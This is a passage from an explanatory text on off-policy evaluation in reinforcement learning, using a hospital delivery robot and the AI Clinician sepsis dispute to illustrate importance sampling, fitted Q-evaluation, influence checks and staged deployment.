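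The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that $\pi$ would take, and the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. The engineer doesn't need to know how wet floors cause slips.

The weights make the estimate unreliable in long episodes. Suppose the robot chose between two speeds at random for ten stretches. A deterministic surrogate would match all ten choices in an average of one trajectory out of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, or about ten trajectories in a log of 10,000. Each matching trajectory has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. The number of matches varies by about three from one log to another, so the estimate would typically be off by nearly 5 points even if every matching delivery earned exactly 15. With 20 stretches, the chance that even one trajectory matches is less than 1%.

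*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. In the example, it gives exactly 15 whenever at least one delivery matches. Dividing this way makes the estimate slightly biased in small samples, but usually much steadier. A *per-decision* version weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions can't affect it. About 5,000 deliveries then count towards the estimated reward for the first stretch and 1,250 towards that for the third, but still only ten towards that for the last.

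A few equal weights can be better than many unequal ones, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Ten equal weights give 10, but nine weights of 1 and one of 100 give only 1.2. In the 2025 sepsis study by Matsson and colleagues, even two offline learning methods designed to stay close to recorded practice had effective sample sizes of only 19.3 and 6.5. Restricting a policy to frequent treatments, as their own method does, gives a larger effective sample size.

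A log from a deterministic teacher causes a different problem. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the teacher on 97% of decisions, and its errors are spread evenly. It then matches the teacher throughout $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of ten-stretch deliveries. Those deliveries get a weight of 1, and the rest get a weight of 0. The estimate will look precise because it uses thousands of deliveries, but it excludes every delivery in which the surrogate would have driven differently. It therefore measures how well the teacher drives when the two agree, not how the surrogate's errors would affect the deliveries.

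### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Porters and doctors don't record the probability with which they chose an action, so the engineer has to estimate $\pi_\beta$ from the log. Small errors in the estimate multiply across steps, so if the true probability is 0.5 at each of ten steps and the estimate is 0.45, the weight is 2.9 times too large.

A log can be useful even if the behaviour policy made no random choices. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, consider a company that always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday. If the company has equally many visitors of the same kind on both days, its log is as good as if it had tossed a coin for each visitor. A hospital could likewise use logs from before and after a software update that made its robot slower on wet floors, provided that the floors were alike in both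 periods, which they would not be if the update came with the first autumn rain.

Strehl and colleagues study single decisions rather than sequences. For a deterministic policy $\pi$ and rewards between 0 and 1, they estimate its value as

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{r_i\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(s_i) = a_i]}{\max\{\hat\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i),\,c\}},$$

where the threshold $c$ stops any weight from exceeding $1/c$. If an action has a probability of 0.01 and $c$ is 0.05, the formula credits the action with a fifth of its true value. Strehl and colleagues prove that, with correct probabilities, the expected estimate never exceeds the policy's true value. The price is that the bound may be very loose for a policy that relies on rare actions.

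This guarantee holds only if rewards are never negative. For the robot, whose slips score −20, the same threshold would make a rare and dangerous action look better than it is. A fast crossing of a wet floor is worth −0.2 on average, and the threshold would shrink that to a fifth, or −0.04. The engineer can restore the guarantee by adding 20 to every reward and subtracting 20 from the final estimate. The estimate for fast crossings is then $19.8/5 - 20 \approx -16$, which doesn't overstate their value but is too far below the true average of −0.2 to be of much use.

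### Building the value backwards

*Fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't need whole trajectories to match. It starts from the fact that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what the policy does next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + \gamma\,Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\,\bigr].$$

The engineer sets $\hat Q_0 = 0$ and computes a target for every row of the log,

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s')),$$

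then fits $\hat Q_k$ to these targets by ordinary regression and repeats. After as many rounds as the longest episode has steps, the average of $\hat Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the starting states is the estimated value of $\pi$. The target differs from that of Q-learning in using the action of the policy under evaluation instead of the highest-valued one, so the procedure doesn't seek out overestimates.

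Suppose a log has two deliveries, each with a dry stretch followed by a wet one. In the first, the robot went fast on both stretches and slipped on the wet one, for rewards of 2 and −20. In the second, it went slow on both, for rewards of 1 and 1. The surrogate would go fast on the dry stretch and slow on the wet one. Neither delivery follows that sequence, so importance sampling gives both zero weight and can't produce a useful estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates in its first round that a slow wet stretch is worth 1, and in its second that a fast dry stretch followed by a slow wet one is worth $2 + 1 = 3$.

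That total combines halves of two deliveries, so it is right only if a wet floor is equally risky after a fast stretch and after a slow one. If the state doesn't include the robot's speed, and the robot reaches the wet floor too fast to slow down in time, the estimate is too high. The regression also outputs values for actions missing from the log, as in Q-learning. When importance sampling is unreliable, the effective sample size is usually tiny, whereas fitted Q-evaluation can be badly wrong and still produce a stable estimate.

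*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

$$\hat Q(s, \pi(s)) + w\,\bigl(r - \hat Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

Suppose the fitted model wrongly values fast driving on wet floors at 2, and the log contains equal numbers of fast and slow crossings. Fast crossings have weight 2 and slow ones have weight 0, so the second term averages $-0.2 - 2 = -2.2$ and corrects the total to $-0.2$. But over many steps the weights multiply as before, and the correction becomes as noisy as importance sampling.

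### Which records hold up the estimate

The deletion test that finds the experiences behind a decision also works on an estimate of a policy's value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define the influence of record $j$ as

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v,$$

where $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without that record. They flag a record if removing it changes the estimate by more than 5%.

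Suppose ten deliveries match the surrogate. Nine earned 15 points and the tenth earned −7 because of a slip, so the weighted estimate is 12.8. Removing the tenth delivery would raise the estimate to 15, a change of 17%, while removing any one of the others would lower it to about 12.6, a change of 2%, so only the tenth is flagged.

Recomputing the estimate once for every record would be slow, so Gottesman and colleagues derive exact formulas for importance sampling and for two forms of fitted Q-evaluation. Their experiments with fitted Q-evaluation value each state and action by averaging over similar recorded ones, its neighbours. The procedure can end in three ways:

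1. If no record exceeds the threshold, the estimate passes this check.
2. If some records do, an expert looks at each one and judges whether the action would plausibly lead to the recorded next state. If the expert rejects a record, the analyst can correct or remove it, limit the estimate to starting states that don't depend on it, or give up the estimate.
3. If an influential record leads to a situation where nobody ever took the policy's next action, the log cannot support an evaluation, and no expert is needed.

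The third outcome amounts to abstaining. Their formulas give a situation without neighbours a value of zero, which may be far from its true value. If all rewards are negative, as in their hospital data, zero is the best possible value, so a situation without neighbours gets the same value as a perfect recovery.

One test of this approach used a simulator of tumour growth. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped it for 15. The log came from a version of the policy that acted at random 30% of the time.

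| Simulated case | Error of the estimate | What the procedure found |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | under 1% | no influential records |
| Too little data | 38% | an influential sequence with a dead end |
| Some randomness in the tumour's response | 8% | influential records that follow the typical course |
| More randomness | 23% | influential records of atypical patients |

In the last two cases, Gottesman and colleagues say what a clinician would conclude, but no clinician took part. The four cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often the procedure is correct.

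A practising intensive care doctor took part in the second experiment, which used MIMIC-III records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded situations. The test data contained 346 patients and 6,863 transitions, six of which had an influence above 5%.

One transition changed the estimate by 29%. The patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, but nobody gave any treatment. The patient was awake, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the doctor judged that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another transition, the patient deteriorated suddenly but the treatment appeared one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers replaced the odd reading with the previous normal one and moved the treatments in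 the second case one step earlier, neither transition exceeded the threshold.

This check is worth running because one record in nearly 7,000 can move an estimate by 29%. The fact that the flags disappeared is weaker evidence that the corrected estimate is right, since replacing an outlier with an ordinary value usually removes its influence. If the low reading was a real dip, the correction also deleted a true event. The 29% should also be interpreted carefully because it is relative to the estimate itself. Rewards in this experiment ran from −1 to 0, so a policy that worked well would have a value near zero, and even small changes would look large as percentages.

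In the robot example, I would not let an expert delete the slip merely because slips are unusual, since rare accidents are often the events the hospital most needs to count. It is safer to correct only recording errors, decide what counts as a recording error before seeing how the correction changes the estimate, and publish the estimate with and without the correction.

Low influence doesn't prove much either, because two errors can mask each other's effect, as they can in attribution, and an unrecorded cause that affects every row won't make any single row stand out. Gottesman and colleagues caution that an estimate can fail in many other ways. They also found that three versions of importance sampling, applied to the same log, depended on different trajectories, so a record's influence depends on the estimator as well as the data.

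### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such an estimate concerns the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis. Every four hours, it sorts a patient's condition into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its treatments were on average reliably better than those of human doctors. They used weighted importance sampling, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100. On records from 128 other hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the policy recommended.

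In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to one of the original paper's comparison policies, which never gives either drug. It scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. Few people would believe that withholding treatment from everyone with sepsis saves lives, so Jeter and colleagues suspected the evaluation method.

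The reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), explains the score by pointing out that a no-drug policy matches only patients who received no drugs, and those were the healthiest. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. Doctors treat all the severe cases and none of the mild ones. Of the mild cases, 5% die, and of the treated severe cases, 40% die, so 120 patients die, or 12%. Weighted importance sampling for "treat nobody" keeps only the 800 mild cases and estimates a mortality of 5%. If 80% of severe cases would die untreated, the policy's true mortality is 20%.

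Komorowski and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't explain the AI Clinician's score. If it did, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They also say that the doctors' policy is closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician's is, yet scores lowest of the three. Their argument rules out the simplest form of the bias but not others. For example, the AI Clinician might recommend a moderate dose in a state where doctors gave moderate doses to the patients who already looked better for reasons not in the record. An estimator that has ranked a probably lethal policy above the doctors' policy needs independent support for its other rankings.

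Jeter and colleagues also claim that the evaluation ignores hard cases, since a death doesn't count against a policy that would have treated the patient differently from the doctor. Komorowski and colleagues answer that importance sampling discards cases where the policy and the doctor disagree, regardless of who was right. They are correct that the weights don't depend on the outcome. But they built 500 candidate models and chose the one with the best lower confidence bound, which can favour policies that happen to disagree with doctors where patients died. Testing the chosen model on other hospitals' records guards against luck in that choice, but not against a pattern common to all the hospitals, such as doctors giving more drugs to patients who look worse.

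Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Their version recommended no treatment during hours when one patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. According to the reply, this was a different model trained on a small and unusual group, and one patient proves little, especially one whose doctors had tolerated very low pressure for over ten hours. These objections seem right, so the reconstruction is weak evidence against the original system.

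The other checks in the reply provide limited support. Simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' treatment, but the dispute is about a different treatment. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of recorded decisions matched the recommended one. But a match with a probability of 5% has a weight of 20, and three such matches in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000. The average patient's record had about 14 steps.

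The two groups also disagreed about the explanation. Komorowski and colleagues had fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict when the doctors and the AI Clinician would each give a drug, and ranked the variables by importance. Jeter and colleagues object that such a ranking doesn't explain any individual dose, and Komorowski and colleagues accept this in their reply. Jeter and colleagues also expected the two rankings to be nearly identical, which is a mistake because the two policies make different decisions.

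The reply calls the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and says it needs testing on new patients. I think the published estimate justified more research and little else. Anyone who makes a similar estimate can start by scoring deliberately bad policies, such as doing nothing or acting at random. If these score higher than recorded practice, a high score for the surrogate is weak evidence that it would perform well.

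### Whether people can predict the policy

Researchers who test explanations on people measure different outcomes. Some measure whether people like an explanation, as when clinicians rated INTERPOLE and POETREE. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studies whether clinicians accept an AI's recommendations for treating sepsis. It also describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient as largely unknowable, so researchers often can't tell whether a clinician was right to accept a recommendation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* uses 24 patient scenarios to measure how far the AI Clinician's suggestions shift doctors' prescriptions. The scenarios include patients for whom its doses of both drugs were similar to human doctors' doses and patients for whom only one was.

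Other studies measure the quality of the decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts rated the possible treatments for each case, and the highest-rated one counted as optimal. The study compares how often critical care physicians chose the optimal treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always agreeing with the AI. This is more informative than the acceptance rate, which a persuasive but false explanation can raise. A useful explanation should make people accept more of the good suggestions and fewer of the bad ones, so a study should report acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions separately.

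None of these measures tests whether someone can predict what the policy will do. To test that, a researcher can give one group of porters the explanation and another group only recorded examples, then show both groups new situations and ask what the robot will do. If the researcher can query the teacher, they can get the correct answers from it without moving the robot.

The result depends largely on which situations are tested. Suppose the explanation is "slow if there is a sign", but the teacher responds to wetness. Careful readers will score 100% if every test floor is either wet and signed or dry and unsigned, but zero, well below guessing, if every floor is either wet and unsigned or dry and signed. A fair test includes both kinds of floor and reports the scores for each separately. It should also have about as many slow answers as fast ones, so that a porter can't score well by always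 saying "fast".

### From silent running to a trial

When the offline tests look good, the hospital can move towards real use in stages. In *silent running*, the surrogate receives live sensor readings and records which speed it would choose, while the current system controls the robot. Comparing these choices with the teacher's real decisions tests the explanation on the states that occur in deployment. A surrogate that will only be used to explain the robot doesn't need to go beyond this stage.

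Running a surrogate silently alongside the controller it may replace lets staff examine each disagreement before it has consequences. At 200 deliveries a day, 15 days provide 3,000 cases for the rule of three, although 15 dry days provide little evidence about wet floors. Silent running also reveals inputs that arrive too late. In the AI Clinician's data, some laboratory results would not yet have reached the doctors when they made the decision, and a live system would have faced the same delay. But the current system still chooses where the robot goes next, so silent running can't expose errors that build on one another.

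In the next stage, supervised use, a porter confirms or changes each speed the surrogate proposes. At first, this is limited to situations with plenty of cases in the held-out tests, and the default is "slow" whenever the surrogate abstains. Porters may make few corrections because the proposals are good or because they have stopped checking them, a risk that also affected the parcel auditors described earlier. To tell the difference, the hospital can hide the proposal in a random sample of decisions and compare what porters choose without it. Where the staff consider both speeds safe, the system can also pick one at random and record the probability, so that later evaluations can use the log for importance sampling.

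The last step is a controlled trial, in which the hospital assigns the old and new controllers at random and compares the results. If slips occur in 1% of deliveries under the old controller, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5% requires about 4,700 deliveries under each controller. Alternating the controllers by ward or by week keeps one from affecting the other's corridors, but it requires more deliveries because those within a ward or a week resemble each other. Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down how many slips would end it. If the vendor changes the software afterwards, the new version should go back to silent running.
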